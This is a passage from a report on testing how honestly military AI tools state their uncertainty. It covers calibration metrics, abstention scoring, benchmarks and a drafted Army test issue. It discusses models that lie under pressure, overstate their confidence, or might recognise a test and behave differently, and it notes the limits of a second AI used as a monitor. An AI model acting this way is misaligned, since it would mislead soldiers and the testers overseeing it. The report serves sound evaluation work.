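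The device calculates this radius from what engineers know about its sensors. Suppose its estimate of its own position is typically off by 4 metres, and its direction error adds 2 metres for every kilometre to the target. At 5 kilometres the direction error is 10 metres. Independent errors partly cancel, so engineers add their squares and take the square root, which gives 10.8 metres. At 10 kilometres the same calculation gives 20.4 metres. The device then scales up this typical error to get the 90% radius.

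Testers need targets whose positions they have surveyed much more accurately than the device can measure them. Typical soldiers then take readings under realistic conditions, and testers record the coordinates, reported radius and actual error for each one. If the reported radii are right, the actual error should be smaller than the reported radius in about 90 of 100 independent readings, though the count would usually vary by chance between 84 and 95.

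A result of 75 would show that the device understated its error, which could lead a commander to attack too close to civilians or friendly troops. A result of 100 would show that it overstated its error, which could lead the commander to pass up a target needlessly. Testers should therefore set both a lower and an upper limit.

A useless report can also produce a good overall result. Suppose a device always reports a radius of 20 metres. The actual error is smaller than this in 98 of 100 readings at short range and 82 of 100 at long range. The total is 180 out of 200, exactly 90%, but the reported radius does not help the soldier tell good coordinates from bad ones. Testers need to check the results separately for each range and for other conditions that affect the error.

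Tests also need to include conditions that the device's error calculation leaves out. If a soldier uses a magnetic compass beside an armoured vehicle, the steel might turn the reading by three degrees. For a target 5 kilometres away, that moves the coordinates by about 260 metres, but the calculation still gives a typical error of 10.8 metres. A system that matches images, such as the Navy's Distributed Targeting System, could match the wrong building and give very precise coordinates for the wrong place.

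Weapons tests do not always compare the error a system reports with its actual error. In August 2016, an F-35 dropped two guided bombs on two targets. Analysts later found that the coordinates from the aircraft's radar map were off by less than the bomb's circular error probable, the radius within which half of such bombs should land. This suggests the coordinates were accurate enough for that weapon, but it does not show whether the aircraft could have shown the pilot how inaccurate they were.

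In another F-35 bombing test that summer, the mission plan, the cockpit display and the bomb held inconsistent values for the target's elevation. Testers could tell that at least one value was wrong without knowing the true elevation. They could use a similar check on an AI tool. If the tool gives a 90% probability that a vehicle is a tank and, when asked separately, a 40% probability that it is not, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

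### Applying these methods to an AI tool

The method for target location error carries over best to a tool that identifies vehicles in drone video. Testers can film vehicles they have already identified, group the tool's answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each group are right. Calibration measures quantify how closely the stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. The method is much harder to apply to a tool that estimates an enemy commander's intentions, because the truth may come out years later or never. Testers could use past cases with known answers, but the tool may have seen those cases in training, and they may be easier than the ones that matter.

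Built-in test offers a way to measure warnings and their effect on users. Suppose the vehicle tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and marks some as doubtful. It marks 80 of the wrong answers, a detection rate of 80%. It also marks 180 of the 900 right answers, so 180 of its 260 warnings are false alarms. Soldiers who find that most warnings are false may ignore them, as the F-35's maintainers learned to cancel familiar codes. A test plan should set limits on both missed mistakes and false alarms, and have data collectors record what soldiers do after a warning.

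Fault isolation has a looser parallel, which would require the tool to give the right reason for its doubt, such as fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. A correct reason could help a soldier decide whether to wait for better video or ask a human analyst.

A drafter can borrow the terms used in navigation integrity but not the very small probabilities. The alert limit would become the level of doubt at which soldiers must stop relying on the tool, and it would depend on the mission. The plan could set the time to alert as the number of seconds within which the tool must withdraw an answer, for example if it identified a vehicle as hostile and later video suggested that it was an ambulance.

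Navigation engineers can justify a probability of one in ten million because they understand the physical causes of error and have independent measurements to check. Nobody understands the causes of error in a large neural network as completely. The network's answer and its confidence also come from the same training, so both can be wrong when it encounters an unfamiliar vehicle.

Adding a second AI model as a monitor may help less than expected. Suppose the tool is wrong in one answer out of 100 and the monitor misses one mistake in 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the tool's mistakes, one answer in 10,000 will be an undetected mistake. But if developers trained both models on similar pictures, the monitor might miss half of the tool's mistakes, raising the rate to one in 200. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, would be a more independent check. Until someone can justify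 a stronger claim, a drafter should set limits that trials can demonstrate, such as 5% or 1%.

Like the software in the year 2000 tests, a navigation receiver or a compass works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Other software can behave differently during a test if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls of its diesel cars. An AI model might learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to, and inspecting its code would not reveal this. Testers would need to make test cases hard to distinguish from ordinary work and compare the results with records from the field.

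## Measuring whether an AI tool states its uncertainty honestly

The vehicle-identification tool gives a percentage with each answer. People who ask whether that percentage is honest may mean any of three things:

- *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. Of the answers given at 90% confidence, about 90% are right.
- *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A tool that discriminates well gives higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.
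- *Strict honesty* is agreement between the confidence a tool states and the confidence its own internal state supports.

A tool can have discrimination, calibration or honesty without the other two. If it reports 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect, but a soldier who takes the figures at face value will trust every mistake. If it is overconfident in fog but displays exactly the figure it computed, it is honest in the strict sense but badly calibrated.

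Testers can score calibration and discrimination from the tool's outputs and a set of known answers. To assess strict honesty, they also need evidence about what happens inside the tool. This may be simple for an image classifier, because the network computes a confidence number and an engineer can check that the screen shows the same number. A tool built on a language model may instead write its confidence as part of its text, and a stated "95%" need not match anything the model computed while producing the answer.

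### Calibration

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain calibration using the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement applies to each percentage separately, so it should rain on about 30% of days with a 30% forecast and about 80% of days with an 80% forecast.

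In this invented example, testers show the vehicle tool 100 video clips of vehicles they have already identified, and the tool uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15 points |
| All answers | 100 | 70 | 70% | |

A *reliability diagram* plots these results with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the tool is overconfident at every level.

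Analysts often reduce the diagram to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). This is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |*cₖ* − *rₖ*|

Here *nₖ* is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *cₖ* is the group's stated confidence, and *rₖ* is the share of its answers that were right. For the vehicle tool, the result is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 15, or 10 percentage points.

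Most tools give confidence figures such as 83% or 91%, so analysts have to group the answers into bands, and their choice of bands affects the result. Wide bands can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a band from 80% to 90% have 80% confidence and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 85%, so the band shows no gap between them.

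Narrow bands create the opposite problem because each contains few answers. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share of correct answers will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, purely by chance. With 100 answers, the average difference is less than four points. A small test can therefore make a well-calibrated tool look miscalibrated. An analyst who chooses the bands after seeing the results can also make a poorly calibrated tool look better than it is.

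### Discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose another tool is also right on 70 of the 100 clips but always gives 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, and it meets even Dawid's stricter requirement. But as with the targeting device that always reports a radius of 20 metres, a soldier can't use the tool's stated confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, exposes this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

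Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A tool that is fully confident in every answer scores 0 if all its answers are right and 1 if all are wrong. The tool that always gives 70% scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

For the tool with three levels of confidence, the sum has three parts:

- At 95%: 45 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95² = 4.625
- At 75%: 18 × 0.25² + 12 × 0.75² = 7.875
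- At 50%: 7 × 0.5² + 13 × 0.5² = 5

The total is 17.5, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.175. This tool scores better than the constant one despite its 10-point calibration error, because its confidence helps a soldier tell good answers from bad ones.

Analysts can split the Brier score to see how much each property contributes. With *r* as the overall share right, and with every answer in a group carrying the same confidence:

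Brier score = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*)(*cₖ* − *rₖ*)² − Σ (*nₖ* / *N*)(*rₖ* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The first term is a penalty for poor calibration. The second is a credit for discrimination, which grows as the groups' shares of correct answers spread further from the overall share. Forecasting texts call this term "resolution", but in test plans that word means answering an issue. The third term depends only on how often the tool is right.

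| | Three levels | Always 70% | Three levels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration penalty | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination credit | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Term for share right | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.21 | 0.1625 |

In the last column, the developer has relabelled the three levels as 90%, 60% and 35% to match the results. Relabelling can remove a calibration error, but it cannot make a tool discriminate. Testers need new clips to check the correction, because the new labels were chosen to fit the original ones.

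A separate measure of discrimination depends only on the order of the percentages, not their size. Testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve. It is 77% for the tool with three levels and 50%, the same as chance, for the constant one.

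A single pass mark for the Brier score can mislead testers because the score also depends on how easy the clips are. A tool that is right on 90% of easy clips and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.09, far better than the three-level tool's 0.175, although its confidence is as uninformative as the constant 70%. Testers should therefore compare tools on the same clips, or compare each tool with one that is right equally often and always gives that accuracy as its confidence. By the second comparison, the three-level tool improves on 0.21 by about 17%.

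### Declining to answer

A tool can also indicate uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". If the tool with three levels of confidence answers only when its confidence is above a certain level, the results depend on how testers score mistakes.

| Clips the tool answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if each mistake costs 3 points |
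|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70 | −20 |
| The 80 with confidence of 75% or 95% | 63 | 17 | 79% | 63 | 12 |
| The 50 with confidence of 95% | 45 | 5 | 90% | 45 | 30 |

A test that counts only right answers favours a tool that always guesses. If each mistake loses three points, the tool that varies its confidence does best when it answers half the clips. The tool that always gives 70% confidence has no basis for choosing which clips to skip, so it can only answer them all and score −20, or answer none and score zero.

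Kalai and colleagues propose putting the rule into the question itself. The instructions would tell a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point for a target of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. (The paper prints two for 75%, but its formula gives three.)

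Testers can repeat the same questions with different confidence targets and check whether mistakes become rarer as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behaviour behavioural calibration. This test suits tools that never give their confidence as a percentage.

A good abstention test also has to measure usefulness, since a tool that declines every question makes no mistakes. Sometimes a vaguer answer is better than none. A tool that cannot identify the model of a tank might still report with 95% confidence that the vehicle is armoured, and that may be all a platoon needs. The score for right, wrong and declined answers does not reflect how serious a mistake is, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Mistaking an ambulance for a tank loses as many points as mistaking a van for a lorry unless the testers set different penalties.

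### Words and long answers

Many tools express confidence in words such as "probably", which testers cannot score until someone defines the range of percentages each word covers. US intelligence analysts have such a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, where "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. If a tool follows that scale, between 55% and 80% of its "likely" answers should be right.

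Even when a scale defines the tool's uncertainty words, soldiers may read them differently. If a soldier takes "likely" to mean 90% and the scale sets it lower, even a perfectly calibrated tool will mislead him or her, so testers should ask users what percentage they understood. Testers should also count how often the tool uses each word, because a tool that writes "may" in every sentence, like the one that always gives 70%, doesn't show users which claims are more certain than others.

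Percentages can be awkward too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model responding that it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. This is well calibrated for a blind guess, but "I don't know" would be more useful.

Long answers are harder to score because they contain many claims. Suppose a tool summarises a day of drone reports in 20 statements, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the summary has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. Testers would therefore need to know whether a single confidence figure for the summary refers to the whole or to a typical statement.

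Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but suggest that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. Testers could split the summary into claims, check each one and compare it with the confidence the tool attached to it. They would have to decide in advance which claims matter, because otherwise a tool could raise its score by adding safe statements, such as "the vehicles were on a road". One wrong identification may also make five later statements wrong, so 20 claims can amount to far fewer than 20 independent trials.

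### Why a model may learn to guess

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to behave as they want, often by rewarding preferred answers.

Pretraining encourages a form of calibration. If a model assigns too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would make it fit the text better, so training tends to remove the error. This calibration applies to the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, which can differ from any confidence it later states in writing.

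Kalai and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in this way must still make a minimum number of mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product could avoid mistakes by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and declining everything else.

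Post-training could teach the model to decline to answer, but common tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that signals its doubts correctly will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details.

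Human raters can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate responses during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure.

Histograms that OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training. But Kalai and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and do not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which can choose what to reward in its own training regardless of what public benchmarks reward.

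The same incentive could arise in a military program. If the only criterion is the share of vehicles correctly identified, the contractor has a reason to deliver a tool that guesses.

### How current models do

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises guessing on difficult factual questions across several fields. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero, so the score is roughly the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

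Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it makes fewer mistakes. Fable's score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. The top three entries for accuracy are all from Anthropic, and the third gets 66%, so Gemini gets at most 66% right and about 12% wrong.

The table also includes two older models, with figures from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and gives the shares implied by the published scores. The last column shows what the same answers would score with a three-point deduction for each mistake.

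| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Score at 3 points per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 | −66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | 54 | at least 30 |

The wrong-answer figures for the older models are calculated from their "hallucination rates", which are 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. The article defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which cannot be right, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 54% right and 88% wrong would add up to more than 100%. The rates make sense as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. On that reading, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave wrong answers to 88% of those questions and declined to answer the rest.

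Newer models answer more questions correctly and make fewer mistakes, but their ranking depends on the penalty for a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when each mistake deducts one point, but lower when it deducts three. Fable 5.1 is close behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the published score but falls to almost zero at the three-point penalty. A model might decline to answer more often if its instructions warned of the higher penalty. The last column is a reason to test this, but it doesn't predict the result.

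These scores measure abstention, not whether a model that states 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

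Both findings can be true. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each of a few listed options. In open conversation, the model must write both the answer and the statement of confidence. Testers should therefore use the format that soldiers will use. They also can't assume that a good score on general knowledge carries over to drone video.

### Honesty under pressure

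A model can give a false answer because it is mistaken or because something in the request leads it to contradict what it would otherwise answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, separates these two cases. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and aims to make someone accept it as true, and a belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one.

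Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples centres on a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test runs as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent.
3. Another language model reads the responses and records which version of the fact each one supports.
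4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers to measure honesty, and the neutral answers with the truth to measure accuracy.

The researchers tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten of them, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60). A rising score on a test of facts is therefore poor evidence of growing honesty. All these models are now old, so their lying rates are weak evidence about current ones.

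The scoring does not count evading a question as lying, so a model that always evaded would get a perfect honesty score. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result in 86.4%, which leaves enough error to matter if two tools have similar scores.

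Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might update the model's beliefs, such as claims of new evidence, because a changed answer would then be reasonable. They also avoided placeholder names like "John Doe", which could make a prompt look like a test.

MASK tests facts rather than confidence, but testers could adapt its method. They could show a language-based tool the same 100 clips twice, once with a neutral request and once with a message that the commander is waiting for a firm answer. Suppose the tool makes the same identifications both times, 70 of them correct, but its average stated confidence rises from 70% to 88%. The tool had no new evidence, so the pressure must have changed its report. This method would miss a tool that exaggerates equally in both cases, because testers would compare only the tool's outputs and not examine the model's internals.

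### Signals inside the model

Researchers have several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty without relying on the confidence it states. The simplest is to ask the same question repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked definite, but the variation showed that the model had no stable answer. Repetition would not have revealed the error if the model had given the same wrong date every time.

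Researchers with access to the model can read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. They can also train a *probe*, a small statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer will be right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence, including the study by Kadavath and colleagues, that this activity helps predict accuracy and uncertainty.

Suppose a vehicle tool states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers, a probe of its internal activity estimates a 60% chance that each is right, and 61 are right. The network then contained information about its uncertainty that the stated confidence left out. This is the closest testers can come to showing a failure of strict honesty. It would not show that the tool intended to deceive anyone, because post-training may have taught it to write "95%" regardless of its internal activity. Whether the tool intended to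 deceive matters little to the soldier, but the developer could try to fix the problem by displaying the probe's estimate instead.

A probe also has limits. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong, so it may learn which kinds of question are hard rather than anything we could call a belief. It may fail on an unfamiliar vehicle for the same reason the tool does. If the probe and the stated confidence disagree, testers still need questions with known answers to find out which is better.

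Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, improved honesty under pressure somewhat but did not eliminate lying.

Military testers may not have the access any of this requires. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it, let alone examine its internal structure. It recommends considering diagnostic equipment that stays in the system after fielding and records inputs, outputs and, in some cases, internal behaviour.

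### What Pentagon guidance asks about uncertainty

The same guidebook's table on how people work with AI comes closest to calling for honest statements of uncertainty. Under "Information Quality: Objectivity", it tells testers to compare "the accuracy and uncertainty of the information provided" with what warfighters need in different operational conditions. The table draws on a framework from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon.

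This instruction covers the right subject but gives no way to score it. The guidebook's section on measuring models explains accuracy, false alarms and missed detections in detail but doesn't name a measure of calibration. It does warn that accuracy can mislead, using the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless.

In the guidebook, "calibration" usually refers to people's trust in a system. A warfighter's trust is well calibrated when their reliance on a system matches the system's performance. This differs from the calibration of the tool itself, so a test plan that requires only "calibration" should specify whether it means the warfighters' or the tool's.

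The guidebook also leaves most testing of generative AI, including tools that write text, to later editions. Its companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. It therefore covers a drone that acts on what it identifies in a video, but not a tool that only reports the same identification to a soldier. Both documents are guidance for developmental testers, so neither requires an operational test agency to measure stated confidence.

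The Pentagon has nevertheless treated this kind of measurement as practical for years. In August 2022, CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) listed "confidence calibration testing" among the algorithm tests the office's resources could support. In December 2024, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of assessments for generative AI projects. A drafter could cite the guidebook's line on accuracy and uncertainty to justify an honesty measure, and ask CDAO for the tools to calculate it.

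## Drafting the issue: a worked example

This example is invented, including the AI assistant, its users, its test and its results. Suppose the Army wants an assistant for brigade intelligence sections, the small staffs that tell the commander of a few thousand soldiers what the enemy is doing. An analyst types a question such as "Which bridges over the river can still carry tanks?" The assistant searches several thousand intelligence reports, writes a short answer, cites its sources and gives its confidence as 90%, 70% or 50%. It can instead reply that the reports do not settle the question.

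An analyst with 20 questions and 90 minutes cannot check every answer against the source reports, so the analyst uses the stated confidence to decide which to check. If many of the answers marked 90% are wrong, those mistakes will probably reach the commander.

### Where the question could go

Making the matter a separate critical operational issue would keep whoever decides on production aware of it, because the test agency has to report an answer to every such issue. If the Army approved the issue with criteria, failing to meet one would be a reason to delay full-rate production. However, the Army wants only a few broad issues, and one about a percentage on a screen could easily become a technical specification.

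Testers could add calibration to the measures under an effectiveness issue the program probably already has, such as "Will the intelligence section answer the commander's questions correctly and in time?" This is the easiest choice to get accepted, because current rules require measures but not issues. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, also has testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so a drafter could borrow its wording for this assistant but not cite it as a requirement. The drawback is that a good overall result can hide a bad result on one measure. If the section answers 85% of the commander's questions correctly, few readers will ask how often the answers marked 90% were wrong.

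If calibration is a critical technical parameter, engineers can score it on a fixed set of questions without any analysts, while the design is still easy to change, and repeat the test after each update. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, each service reviews a system's progress against its critical technical parameters before operational testing. The U.S. Army's 2006 regulation calls for delaying a test if the system has little chance of meeting them and nobody can fix the problem in time. A parameter could therefore stop a badly calibrated assistant before it took up analysts' time, but it could not show what analysts do with the confidence the assistant reports.

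Only a contract term binds the vendor directly. It could require the vendor to log every answer with its confidence, let testers hide the confidence display, and give notice of each update. Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations help program managers write contracts that give testers access to the developer's models and data. A contract could also require a given level of calibration, but the vendor can't promise how analysts will behave.

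A program can use more than one of these. This assistant warrants its own issue because analysts use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check. The program should also measure calibration during development and use the contract to ensure that operational testers get the logs and control over the display they will need. For a tool that drafts leave forms, a measure under an existing issue would be enough.

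### The draft

The draft follows the Army's format of issue, scope, criteria and rationale.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue | Will analysts be able to tell from the assistant's stated confidence which of its answers they can rely on? |
| Scope | Trained analysts in a brigade intelligence section, with 90 minutes for 20 questions. Questions of fact about enemy units, places and times. Report files with errors, gaps and enemy deception at the rates seen in past operations. "Confidence" means the chance that the whole answer is true. Excludes forecasts of what the enemy will do. |
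| Overconfidence criterion | More than 85% of the answers marked 90% are right. |
| Abstention criterion | The assistant declines more than 70% of the questions that the reports cannot settle, and fewer than 15% of those that they can. |
| Decision criterion | Analysts who see the confidence submit more right answers than analysts who see the same answers without it. |
| Standard of proof | For each criterion, an assistant exactly at the limit has no more than a 5% chance of passing. |
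| Rationale | In past exercises, 15% of the statements that analysts themselves called firm were wrong, and the assistant's firmest answers should be more reliable than that. Reports could not settle about one question in five. Confidence figures that do not improve analysts' work are a distraction. |

The issue does not use the word "honest" because issues should be about the unit, and strict honesty depends on what happens inside the model. Testers with access to the model can compare its internal signals with its stated confidence as a separate test objective.

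The scope defines "confidence" because users disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. An analyst who believed that would make the mistake that the display should prevent. The analysts' training should therefore include the definition, and testers should ask afterwards what each analyst thought the figure meant.

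The limit for overconfidence is 85% because, if it were 90%, a perfectly calibrated assistant that is right exactly 90% of the time would fail the test 95% of the time. The limit must therefore be below the stated figure, and the rationale must justify the gap. Here the rationale compares the assistant with analysts who work without it. The Army's regulation recommends this kind of baseline, using existing data rather than a new test where possible.

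The abstention criterion has two halves because an assistant could pass one by declining every question and the other by declining none. The share of questions with no answer in the reports affects the overconfidence result, since any answer to such a question is wrong. If the test included far more of these questions than analysts ask, a well-calibrated assistant would look overconfident. The testers should therefore match the share in the analysts' logs, which is one in five in this example.

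An assistant that reported 90% confidence in every answer could still meet both of these criteria, but it should fail the decision criterion, because a constant figure does not help analysts choose which answers to check. An assistant that reported too little confidence might also fail it, because analysts would waste time checking good answers.

### Do people decide better when they see the confidence?

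Experiments on whether accurate confidence figures improve people's decisions have had mixed results. The best evidence that they can comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Marusich of the Army Research Laboratory, Bakdash and colleagues. In the paper's first experiment, 445 people made judgments such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no help, a second saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its uncertainty. People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the prediction.

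The researchers used the known right answers to check the quality of the uncertainty figures before showing the figures to anyone. They say their method is not meant for real use, where nobody has the answers in advance. The experiment shows what good figures can do, but it does not show that a fielded assistant will produce them.

Poor confidence figures can do harm. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer reasoning questions, then revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer, with or without its confidence. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points in both groups. Seeing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it made people surer of themselves. People initially overestimated their own accuracy by about 4 points. That overestimate grew by 4.2 points when they saw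 only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. The models were badly overconfident, and all are now old. The same display might do better with a calibrated model, so the draft tests calibration as well as decisions.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no gain either. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw no uncertainty were right 65.7% of the time, and people who saw one overall uncertainty figure were right 61.7%. With 48 people in each group, chance could easily explain that difference. The form of the display did change behaviour. People agreed with the AI more often when it highlighted its uncertainty word by word, and they did fewer searches of their own when it gave a figure for each step of its reasoning.

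How often analysts agree with the AI is therefore a poor measure of success. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer AI answers but did not make people more accurate. The decision criterion therefore counts correct answers in the analysts' finished work. The time limit also matters, because an analyst with unlimited time could check everything and would not need the AI's stated confidence.

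Even good calibration may not be enough. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Standard calibration cut the forecasting model's average calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, but this alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. The researchers then adjusted the figures for the way people misjudge probabilities. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, for example, the adjusted system reports 90% when the true chance is 80%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely.

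That adjustment would make this assistant fail the overconfidence criterion. Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better when an AI model overstated its confidence. So a vendor could have a reason to exaggerate even if it cared only about the analysts' results. The draft doesn't allow this because a figure that misstates the chance of being right would mislead any analyst who has learned to read it literally, and anyone who combines it with other evidence. Testers should score both criteria on the same display, so that a vendor can't use accurate figures to pass one and persuasive figures to pass the other.

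The analyst's own knowledge also matters. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing an AI model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but did not improve their joint decisions. People also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so they had little to add. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows mathematically that a rational user can make the best possible decisions if the system's confidence fits with the user's own, and that developers can achieve this by calibrating the system separately within different groups of cases. Testers could ask analysts how sure they are before showing them the assistant's answer, then check whether answers marked 90% are equally reliable when the analyst is sure and when the analyst is not.

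Most of these experiments used members of the public, and intelligence analysts may behave differently. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, concludes that nobody yet knows how analysts use uncertainty statements from large AI models. Dreslin and Baweja had designed an interview study but not yet run it. They cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts interpreted uncertainty inconsistently, whether it was shown in words or pictures. The Army therefore has no published figure for how much the display should help, and has to measure the effect with its own analysts.

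### Sizing the trial

The overconfidence criterion needs enough answers marked 90% to distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 85%. Suppose the testers accept a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true rate is 85%, and want an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 90%. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers is:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.90 − 0.85))²

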